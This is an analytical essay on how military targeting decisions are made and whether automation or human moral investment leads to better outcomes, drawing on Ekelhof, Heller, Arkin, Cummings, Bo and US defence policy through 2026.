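# Human Limits, Moral Investment and Automation in Military Targeting Decisions

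## How an attack is authorised and what a commander cannot know

Military targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, check that choice, and decide how and when to strike. A commander, advised by intelligence staff, weapons planners and lawyers, has the authority to approve an attack. Over the past decade, staff have used software for a growing share of their work, and some weapons can now find and strike targets after launch without further human input.

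People disagree about whether this trend will spare civilians or endanger them. Some scholars and officials argue that because commanders have poor information, little time and minds prone to known errors, machines could prevent some of the killing that people now do by mistake. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on artificial intelligence in national security, lists "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" among the benefits of adopting AI well. Opponents reply that a good decision to kill needs moral investment, which no machine has. By moral investment they mean an understanding of what killing is and a personal stake in having decided rightly.

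Many people settle parts of the decision to strike, some of them long before anyone has seen the target. Ekelhof (2018) shows this in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drawing on military courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Both sides tend to speak misleadingly of "the decision", as if one person made it at one moment.

### A planned strike

Take an invented case: a warehouse on the edge of a town, which an enemy brigade may be using to store rockets.

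In a NATO operation, the alliance's member states first decide to intervene and then pass down political guidance that already includes approved sets of targets, such as ammunition stores. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns this guidance into military tasks. Ekelhof notes that the guidance is often broad and vague, and quotes US Air Force doctrine, which warns that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

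Then an imagery analyst notices trucks arriving at the warehouse at night. Analysts build a file on what the building is, who uses it and how it serves the brigade. Other intelligence staff vet the file by checking whether the evidence supports the claim. Operations staff and a legal adviser validate the target by assessing whether striking it would serve the campaign's objectives and comply with the law and the force's own rules of engagement. A subordinate command, such as the air component, nominates the warehouse, and the joint headquarters ranks it against other nominations on a prioritised list.

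Weapons planners then match a weapon to the building, or propose something other than a bomb. Specialists estimate the civilian harm. In the American method, they work out how far the weapon's effects reach, look for civilian buildings within that distance, and try a smaller bomb or a different fuse if they find any. If homes are still within reach, they estimate casualties from tables of how many people usually occupy such buildings by day and by night. Because the tables give only usual occupancy, they cannot account for a family that moved into the warehouse office last week.

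The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides whether to approve the attack after reviewing the evidence, the proposed weapon, the estimate of civilian deaths and the lawyer's advice. If the estimate exceeds a ceiling that higher command has set, the request goes to a higher level. After approval, an aircrew plans the mission and must break off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

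According to Ekelhof, intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. The commander who approves the warehouse strike can question the file or send it back, but has almost certainly never seen the warehouse.

### An urgent strike

Suppose a drone operator sees a truck-mounted rocket launcher pull out from under a bridge near a village and raise its tubes. Nobody has nominated this launcher as a target, although political guidance may have marked launchers in general as time-sensitive targets. American forces describe what follows as six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

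A few people in an operations centre do the same jobs in minutes. The drone crew in effect nominates the launcher by reporting it. An intelligence analyst verifies the sighting against any other available feeds while the crew keeps the camera on the launcher. A specialist runs a shortened estimate of civilian harm, a legal adviser listens in or stands by, and the officer who holds engagement authority for that sector approves or refuses the attack.

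The commander lacks different information in each case. The warehouse file may be detailed but out of date. The video of the launcher truck is live, but it does not show who is walking up the lane outside the frame or who was sitting in the cab ten minutes earlier.

### What the law asks of the commander

Three rules of the law of war apply to both strikes. The treaty that states them most fully is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these rules as binding custom.

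Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and on military objectives. A warehouse becomes a military objective when its use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and its destruction would bring a definite advantage at the time. If the brigade removes the rockets for good, the building normally becomes civilian again. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but the treaty gives no formula for comparing the two. Precautions require those who plan and decide on attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, for instance by striking when the street is empty.

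The words "expected" and "feasible" tie the judgement to what the commander could know beforehand. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet pursuit. The pursuit never came, but the judges acquitted him on that charge because the danger as it appeared to him at the time could have led him honestly to think the destruction necessary. In its 2003 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said proportionality should be judged from the standpoint of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances who makes reasonable use of the information available. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard.

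It protects a commander whom the enemy deceived, but not one who skipped an easy check. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, applied the same idea to software in an interview with Lyngaas for *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report of May 2026. He said an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on the output of any AI system behind it. If he is right, automation probably raises the standard expected of commanders as well as helping them meet it, because once a program can compare a target file with this month's satellite images in seconds, a commander will have trouble justifying a failure to run it.

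A strike can pass this test and still kill the wrong people. The legal question is whether the commander deserves blame, while much of the case for automation concerns how many civilians die. A machine could reduce civilian deaths without making anyone more law-abiding, and an argument about compliance does not settle whether automation would reduce those deaths.

### Four things that go wrong

Suppose the warehouse contained no rockets, and the bomb hits it and kills a dozen people sheltering there. "Human error" could mean several things here, and the remedy depends on which one occurred.

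Perhaps the brigade moved the rockets out three weeks earlier and nobody had looked since. Careful reading of the file would not have revealed this, because it is an epistemic limit, a limit on what the decision-maker can know at the time. Automation is most obviously useful here, since it can pull in more sources, detect that the newest image is a month old, and flag records that disagree. Bloomberg News reported in June 2026 that targeting experts hoped for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. But a program cannot report what sensors didn't record, and agreement among three databases is weak evidence if two of them copied the entry from the third. Corn told Lyngaas, "The AI is only as good as the data it can draw on", and added that the same holds for people.

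Another possibility is that the staff misread evidence in the file. The trucks were delivering food to displaced families, and a local aid schedule in the file listed the deliveries, but analysts who expected rockets took them for resupply. This is a reasoning limit, a failure to make good use of available information. The specific fault is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. Software could in principle apply the same standard to every file. It could also show how often similar night-time truck traffic turned out to be innocent, provided someone had recorded the innocent cases. But a model trained on the analysts' past labels may simply repeat their mistakes across every file it processes.

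Lack of time and attention also limits reasoning, but here more time can help. An analyst who wrongly reads trucks as resupply may still do so after a week's thought, while another would have caught the error with an extra hour but was on the ninetieth file of the shift. Retired general Michael Kurilla, in remarks that Lyngaas reported, said a system he helped build at US Central Command, now in use against Iran, could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Staff work on many targets in parallel, so this doesn't mean that anyone approves a strike in 86 seconds, but it suggests how little attention each target might get. Automation can remove a good deal of drudgery. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that before the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir, people moved detections by hand across eight or nine separate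 systems. Commanders decide whether to use the hours saved for checking or for more strikes.

The last possibility is that commanders are uncertain about values. Suppose the rockets are there, everyone knows it, six people live next door, and the brigade will probably fire on a town tomorrow. Two well-informed and well-rested commanders could still disagree about whether to strike, because they are uncertain how much risk to the six people is justified to protect others. A program might help them to be consistent by showing how they decided similar cases, or it might find an option that protects both groups better. It cannot discover from the data how much weight each group's safety should get, because somebody has to choose that, either in the operations room or earlier, when setting the program's thresholds. Lyngaas reports that the technology is not ready to weigh how much civilian harm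 is acceptable, and that experts say people should never hand over this judgment. Better engineering might overturn the claim about readiness, but it would not affect the moral claim.

Real strikes usually involve a mix of these difficulties. They are worth separating because people often use a good argument about one as if it settled another. For example, a better sensor doesn't resolve doubts about whether machines should weigh lives, and a conscientious commander can still be relying on an outdated database.

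### Software that informs, software that recommends, weapons that choose

"Automation" also covers more than one kind of software. Some software only fuses data. It puts satellite images, radio intercepts and drone video on one map, and people work out what they show. Other software recommends targets, for example by flagging the warehouse as a probable rocket store and ranking it above forty other buildings. Both kinds are decision-support systems, and one product may do both. Lyngaas writes that in Stanley's demonstration, Maven identified possible military targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders to consider.

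Going from fusing data to making recommendations can be a small technical step, but it is a big change for the person at the screen. A ranked list already contains an answer, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, separates such weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its autonomous category includes operator-supervised weapons, which select targets while a person watches and can stop them. Academic writers say a human is "in the loop" in roughly the semi-autonomous case and "on the loop" in the supervised one.

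Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on more than its hardware. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The drones can carry out the whole mission cycle themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts radar emitters, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s.

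It can also be unclear what the operator has selected. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person chose the formation as the target, but it no longer exists in the form that person judged, so it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

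### The American rules in 2026

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the public text is the January 2023 revision. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. Many campaigners want a stronger safeguard, "meaningful human control", but that term has no agreed definition either.

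Most of the directive concerns permission. An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Reviewers must check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases or ships by shooting down incoming materiel in sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

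The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, made this point about the older version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and added that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either. Yet a Pentagon official told both Lyngaas and NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with a directive that defines weapons able to attack without further operator intervention and sets out how to get them approved. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is a much weaker assurance.

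The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a program that only proposes the warehouse as a target. If Ekelhof is roughly right about the share of targeting that intelligence staff perform, software could change most of the process without triggering a senior review. A later CSIS paper, *Defining Autonomy* (2026), would close this gap by treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

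On 5 June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December. The 2023 version therefore remains the best available guide, though the department may have changed it very recently or without announcement. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a planned command for unmanned forces is to reach initial operational capability by October 2027.

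The US Senate's defence bill, as it stood in June, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS observed that the drafters did not specify what that judgement would look like. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* contrasts the Senate's proposals with a January 2026 order that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models.

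Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces choose targets, which the weapons directive does not cover. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document, found a new chapter on the future of targeting. It describes current practice as human-in-the-loop, with a person initiating actions, and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, and to "increase the tempo of operations". That suggests at least some of the time saved will go into more strikes.

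The same edition adds material on reducing civilian harm and warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". The edition acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg News, does not provide them.

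When asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter describes a possible future. But the official made no promise about that future and did not say which decisions count as critical.

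Under the new doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. In the warehouse case, the responsible officer read a file and approved the attack. Under the arrangement the new chapter foresees, the responsible officer would be one who watched a system begin an attack and did not stop it. A court applying the reasonable commander standard would then have to ask what that officer could have noticed in the time available.

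## The case that automation would decide better than commanders

An officer who watches a system begin an attack is there to catch its mistakes. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that people are bad at this job and often bad at choosing targets themselves. Heller is a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. His argument has four premises:

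1. Critics who say that autonomous weapons will never obey the law of war as well as people do are comparing the machine with an idealised soldier. This soldier sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and does what he meant to do.
2. Real soldiers decide badly, above all when they are frightened, tired or short of time.
3. Much of the law of targeting turns on facts that an observer can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, and only sometimes on what a person intends.
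4. Engineers can improve machines faster than anyone can train bias out of people.

Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, at least in many situations. He accepts that this argument, which is about consequences, cannot persuade people who would reject such weapons even if they killed fewer civilians.

Some critics of autonomous weapons do idealise soldiers. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that a weapon without emotions could not judge what a person intends, which assumes that soldiers, who have emotions, can. Other critics were more careful. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that people are fallible and that states might have a duty to use robots if these obeyed the law better than people did.

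The evidence that real soldiers decide badly comes largely from experiments on bias, fatigue and fear, and most of it concerns people holding a weapon or watching an unidentified aircraft on a screen. A commander reviewing the warehouse file has more time, a lawyer to consult and perhaps more rest. Confirmation bias can still distort that commander's decision, but the argument for automation is stronger for the urgent strike on the rocket launcher than for the planned strike on the warehouse.

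### How much depends on visible facts

Whether someone is a lawful target depends more on visible facts, and less on intentions, than people often assume. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target even when asleep or privately determined never to fire. Surrender also depends on conduct. According to the Red Cross commentary that Heller cites, soldiers surrender by laying down their arms and raising their hands, an aircrew by waggling the wings, and a ship's crew by ceasing fire and lowering the flag. Someone who wants to surrender but gives no such sign remains a target, while anyone who gives the sign is protected even if the other side suspects a trick. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities also usually depends on the act itself, so carrying ammunition to troops on the front line counts, whatever the carrier's reasons.

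However, a fact that is visible in principle can still be hidden in practice. *Beyond the Ban*, a 2022 article by Trabucco and Heller, breaks two cases down into separate acts of recognition. In one, a civilian truck loaded with building supplies stands in an area where enemy forces operate. The attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies rather than ammunition. A good camera may be enough for the first three. If a tarpaulin covers the load, an epistemic limit prevents both people and machines from identifying it.

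The other case happened in Afghanistan. Women were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy had attacked before. American soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and mistook the women for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one woman and injured four. Trabucco and Heller think a machine might eventually do better, partly because people who hold a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. That is plausible for the sickles, but software that had learned to identify women by their headscarves would also have mistaken these women for men.

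### Whether machines improve faster than people

Heller bases his claim about improvement partly on the armed forces' own research. A review for the US Army found that techniques such as asking soldiers to consider the opposite of what they are about to decide take time that combat rarely allows. Canadian defence researchers concluded that no broad remedy would work. Warning people about their biases does little, and telling them they will have to account for their decisions helps only somewhat. The one promising technique for dealing with emotion is to change the setting in which people choose, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food first. Heller objects that armies cannot arrange the setting of a firefight.

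Commanders can control working conditions in a headquarters, though. They can have a second team argue against the warehouse file, or limit how many files an analyst handles in a shift. The evidence strongly supports Heller's pessimism about training for infantry under fire, but supports it much less for the staff who do most targeting work.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, his 2025 reply to critics, Heller points out that a program can train on far more situations than a soldier can, and that its training does not have to recreate the fear of death. He adds that scientists have already reduced bias in AI systems outside the military. Even if he is right about all of this, machines may never decide better than commanders, because they could improve quickly and still have far to go, or stop improving before they get there.

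### What a state would have to show

In the 2025 reply, Heller sets a comparative standard for autonomous weapons. A state may use such a weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would in that situation. The state must show that the weapon meets this standard.

A machine therefore only has to match human soldiers, but it has to do so in each setting where it is used. A weapon that matches human crews against warships in open water would still have to be shown to match soldiers in a market street. Heller expects machines to outperform soldiers fairly soon in some air and sea combat, but thinks they may take decades to meet the standard in close fighting in dense cities, and might never meet it. Trabucco and Heller suggest that where a machine struggles, its users could restrict it to categories of target that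 are unquestionably lawful. Heller also thinks that a state with a better machine would have to use it, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians.

The standard measures obedience to the law rather than the number of civilian deaths, and the two can differ because of honest mistakes. Heller assumes that obeying the law is the best available way to limit those deaths, though he grants that this is not self-evident. Anyone applying the standard would have to say whether they were counting violations of the law or civilian deaths. Heller seems to mean wrongful killings, since he treats a soldier's mistaken killing of a child as a violation in itself.

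He also names no outside examiner and no level of proof, though he insists that states must not leave the legal review of new weapons to the companies that sell them. In practice, a defence ministry would judge its own weapon on evidence that it could keep secret.

### Children with toy guns

The example Heller discusses at greatest length is a Human Rights Watch hypothetical in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The organisation argued that a soldier could identify with the mother's fear and recognise the game, while a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

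Heller varies the details. If the guns are recognisably toys, the soldier may not fire, even if the children hate him and wish him dead. The decision then depends only on telling a toy from a rifle, which is the kind of task that suits a machine. If the toys look exactly like real rifles, the decision may depend on the mother's words instead, and a machine that hears and translates the word "toy" would have an advantage over a soldier who doesn't speak her language. But if the guns look real and she shouts nothing so clear, Heller concedes that a person would be better at understanding why she is afraid and at seeing that the children are playing.

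An ideal soldier would then read the mother's face as fearful rather than angry, see that the children are playing, infer that they are taking no part in the fighting, and lower his weapon.

Heller then describes a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. It is hot, noisy fighting surrounds him, and the boys are fifteen. This soldier may well mistake fear for anger or play for attack, or may pull the trigger by reflex. He still has the human ability to understand the scene, but he is in no state to use it.

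This works as a reply to people who assume that soldiers will use that ability, but it does not show that a machine would spare the boys. Heller has changed only the soldier, and he has already conceded that the machine cannot understand this version of the scene, so the soldier and the machine might both fire.

A better argument for the machine is that it doesn't need to understand the game. Nobody has to protect it from being shot, so its designers could forbid it to fire until someone has fired at it. Heller similarly thinks a machine could wait longer for evidence when enemies may be pretending to surrender, because it has no instinct for self-preservation. But its owners might set it to fire early if it was expensive, or if it was guarding troops who could die while it waited. Some of this advantage also comes from distance rather than autonomy. A person operating an armed robot from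 a safe room isn't afraid for his life either, although he may see the mother's face badly or not at all.

### Arkin's ethical governor

More than a decade before Heller's article, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to build the part of a weapon that would keep it within the law. Trabucco and Heller summarise six reasons Arkin gave for optimism. A robot can hold its fire even when doing so puts it at risk, and it feels no hatred or exhaustion. Its sensors should eventually surpass human sight. It does not discard evidence that conflicts with expectations, and it combines information faster than people can. In a team with human soldiers, it could also report those who broke the law.

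*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component that sits between a robot's planning software and its weapons. For example, the planning software on an armed drone might propose firing a missile at the rocket launcher near the village.

The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that rules can apply to, such as "the object is a rocket launcher", "it is inside the area of operations" and "there are houses 80 metres away".

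It then checks the proposal against prohibitions that programmers have drawn from the laws of war and the force's rules of engagement. If the launcher stood in the courtyard of a protected hospital, a single prohibition would block the attack.

Before the drone can fire, the governor must also find an obligation, a rule in the drone's orders that requires it to attack this kind of target in this place. Without one, the drone defaults to doing nothing, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot when in doubt.

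If an obligation applies, the governor compares the available weapons and ways of using them to find the combination that would destroy the launcher with the least harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if even that combination would do more harm than its settings allow.

When the governor blocks an attack, the weapon does not fire, which Arkin and colleagues call the null response. The governor notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and shows the operator which constraint the attack might have broken.

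The design shows that software can apply written rules consistently once it has a description of the scene, but the governor does not ensure that the description is correct. If the drone's vision software labels a water tanker as a rocket launcher, the drone will still destroy the tanker even if every later step works perfectly. A person also still has to set the harm limit.

Operators could also override the system. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan examine the consequences in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, and describe a "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission. Paul Hyman reported in *Communications of the ACM* that a message would go to military lawyers for review after the event, which Arkin hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. Allowing overrides makes sense if the governor may be wrong, but it returns the final decision to the person whose judgement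 the governor was meant to restrain.

According to an abstract reposted by the arts group FoAM, the wider architecture also included "affective functions" that would adapt the robot's behaviour after it had done something unethical. One of the demonstration videos that Hyman lists is about guilt in an autonomous robot. All this remained research. Arkin and colleagues presented the governor as a prototype, and Arkin told Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use his work. Like Heller, he did not promise perfection, and course slides from Tufts University quote him as doubting that an unmanned system could be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield".

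### Certifying the weapon before it is used

Many campaigners want meaningful human control as a safeguard. Heller takes as typical a definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts. It requires a person who knows what is happening in the target area, has enough time to deliberate about the target and can quickly call off the attack. Heller replies that this again assumes an idealised human, now at a screen. The operator may trust the machine too much or too little, or may fail to shift from boredom to full attention in the seconds that matter, and nobody could follow every member of a swarm.

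Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed an alternative called meaningful human certification in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). It has two layers. A senior decision-maker first certifies that a target is legitimate and says under what conditions. Separately, people test whether the weapon can identify and hit such a target under those conditions more reliably than a human.

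In Cummings's view, a cruise missile aimed at a well-mapped warehouse would pass the weapon test. She says that the Tomahawk, which navigates by comparing the scene below with stored maps, is much more accurate than a pilot. A weapon that searched for rocket launchers around a village would have failed the test when she wrote. The vision software of the time could misread a school bus if it was lying on its side, and battlefields are full of vehicles in odd positions. For moving or unexpected targets, she wants proof that the weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances".

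Heller uses Cummings's term but asks only that the machine do at least as well as soldiers. Cummings's stricter version is safer, because tests are inexact and a weapon that matches people in a trial may perform slightly worse in the field. She would also end the indemnity that protects American weapon makers when their products cause accidents in battle.

Both prefer certification because people make the decision before a battle, when officers and engineers can sleep, consult colleagues and think slowly. Cummings contrasts this with an incident over northern Iraq in 1994, when American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People were in control throughout, and one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths.

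Her other example fits the proposal poorly. In May 1999 an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists and injuring more than twenty people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error. Cummings accepts that people make mistakes when they certify targets, and says it is at least clear who is accountable. But strikes on fixed targets normally take days or weeks to plan, and no test of the bomb could have caught a mistake in the map. Moving the decision to a calmer moment helps when stress limits reasoning, but it doesn't correct false information, and it may leave information more out of date by lengthening the gap between decision and strike.

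Certification also depends on tests that predict how a weapon will behave in places its makers have not seen. Cummings wrote in 2019 that engineers could not yet predict when a vision program would misidentify an object, even in civilian systems such as driverless cars. The certification she preferred therefore required work that others still had to do, and in the meantime she wanted people to keep identifying moving targets.

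### Who sets the human benchmark

Even if Heller is right about every human failing he lists, that does not show that machines fail less often. That would require error rates for both humans and machines in the same kind of situation, with the same information available.

Trabucco and Heller propose that researchers identify the mental tasks that each rule of war requires, measure how well machines and soldiers now perform them, estimate how much each could improve, and then map the situations in which one would do better than the other. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had made such a systematic comparison, and they called their own treatment of the truck and the sickles impressionistic. A year later, Heller nonetheless wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before machines did better. In his 2025 reply, he calls this a prediction that could prove wrong.

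Marta Bo (2025), a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, doubts that anyone can compare human and machine targeting decisions. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, she notes that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and that military secrecy makes them hard to get. States have not agreed on how much error they would tolerate from a machine. An accuracy rate describes performance on a sample of data, and a new war may differ greatly from that sample. Her deeper objection is that a program that sorts objects correctly is not yet applying the law, which requires judgement about context and values. She adds that most armed forces plan to combine people with AI, so a mistaken strike will often have human and technical causes that nobody can neatly separate.

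Heller calls the worry about benchmarks legitimate, since psychologists cannot reproduce real combat or let their subjects die. But he says their experiments still indicate how likely soldiers are to make mistakes, and that Bo gives no reason to doubt the studies Heller cites. Extensive figures also exist on how often soldiers hit what they shoot at. He answers the objection about training data by saying that no army can rehearse its soldiers for every situation either. He thinks Bo never explains why recognising a tank or a surrender requires anything beyond classifying what one sees.

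The reply shows that soldiers often err, but a benchmark has to be a rate. Marksmanship scores measure whether a bullet hits the intended person, not whether that person was a lawful target. Trabucco and Heller cite an estimate that misidentification caused nearly half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, while Heller's 2023 article cites another that it caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Even if the two estimates agreed, they would describe the causes of civilian harm and not how often soldiers were wrong about whether to attack. Calculating that rate also requires the number of correct decisions, including the times when soldiers saw a farmer and held their fire.

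The case for automation also depends on which human the machine is compared with. Heller cites Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two critics of autonomous weapons, as accepting the comparison with people, but their standard is "a competent and conscientious human soldier". That is a much higher standard than a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours. Heller's wording suggests a comparison with the soldiers whom the state would otherwise send. This is sensible for a commander choosing between those soldiers and a machine on a given day, but as a rule for approving weapons it has the odd result that an army that trained its soldiers badly could approve a worse machine.

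A fair comparison of error rates per decision could still mislead about the total number of errors. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 4 of every 100 engagements and a machine does so in 3. If the machine is cheap and quick enough that its owners fight 2,000 engagements instead of 1,000, wrongful attacks rise from 40 to 60. Heller raises a version of this problem when he says that the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier for democratic states to go to war. He adds that the same is true of most weapons of the past century.

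If nobody has measured human error, as Bo objects, nobody can claim to know whether people or machines decide better. But Heller puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, so under his own rule the missing data count against using it. A state could probably meet that burden where there are very few civilians or none, as in missile defence or an attack on a submarine at sea. To use the weapon in a village street, it would first have to find out how often its own soldiers get such decisions wrong.

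## The case that moral investment makes human decisions better

If a state gathered those figures and found that its machine made fewer mistakes in village streets than its soldiers did, some critics of autonomous weapons would drop their objection. Others would still oppose using the machine, because they believe that something that cannot understand death should not kill people.

These critics differ on why moral investment matters. Some think it improves outcomes, because a commander who has it will kill fewer of the wrong people. Others think killing without it is wrong even when the outcomes are better, which philosophers call a deontological objection. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, define such an objection as one that would count against autonomous weapons even if they won a just war with the fewest possible casualties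 on all sides.

It is easy to confuse the claim that human moral investment leads to better outcomes with the moral objection that killing by machine is disrespectful. Good data on error rates could refute the claim about outcomes without answering the moral objection, and proving that machine killing is disrespectful would not show that any civilian is safer with a human in charge.

### Four ways that caring might help

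A person who feels the weight of killing may look harder for evidence against an attack. In the warehouse case, an analyst who pictured a family asleep inside might have gone back to the file and found the aid schedule. Skerker and colleagues write that people who understand the value of life will weigh civilian deaths "with an appropriate reluctance". Their point is about respect for the civilians, but reluctance could also improve accuracy, because an analyst who hopes the warehouse holds no rockets has a motive to check. She may also picture the town that the rockets would hit, though, and that gives her a motive to believe the rockets are there.

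Engineers can imitate some of this reluctance by making a weapon wait for greater certainty, or by having a program list the evidence against striking each target. It is much harder to make a program look for a kind of evidence that nobody thought of.

People may also notice morally relevant facts that no rule foresaw. One of the two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules. If the crew of the rocket launcher had lowered its tubes and were using the truck to drag a broken-down bus off a railway crossing as a train approached, the launcher would still be a lawful target. A drone operator might see at once that the attack should wait until the line is clear, but an estimate of civilian harm based on the missile's blast would leave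 out the train.

Much current software learns from labelled examples, so nobody has to write down a complete moral code before it can produce an answer. That helps when a new case resembles the old ones, but a launcher on a railway crossing probably doesn't. Still, unforeseen facts are only one source of wrongful deaths. Skerker and colleagues distinguish empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, from practical mistakes, such as reacting too slowly, and moral mistakes, which means weighing known facts wrongly. They think machines could make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do. If misidentification causes as many deaths as in the estimates Heller cites, a machine that failed to recognise why the train mattered might still kill fewer people by mistake than soldiers would.

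A person can also hold fire when the law permits killing. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories of "naked soldiers" in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, worried that autonomous weapons would remove the moment when someone thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful".

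Heller replies that the law does not require compassion, so a machine that never spares a lawful target breaks no rule. This is correct, but Orwell's compassion still saved a man's life. Heller's other reply, which bears more directly on outcomes, is that anyone who counts the lives compassion saves must also count the civilians whom soldiers kill deliberately because they lack it. Nobody seems to have either total. The two totals would also count different people, because mercy like Orwell's mostly saves enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets.

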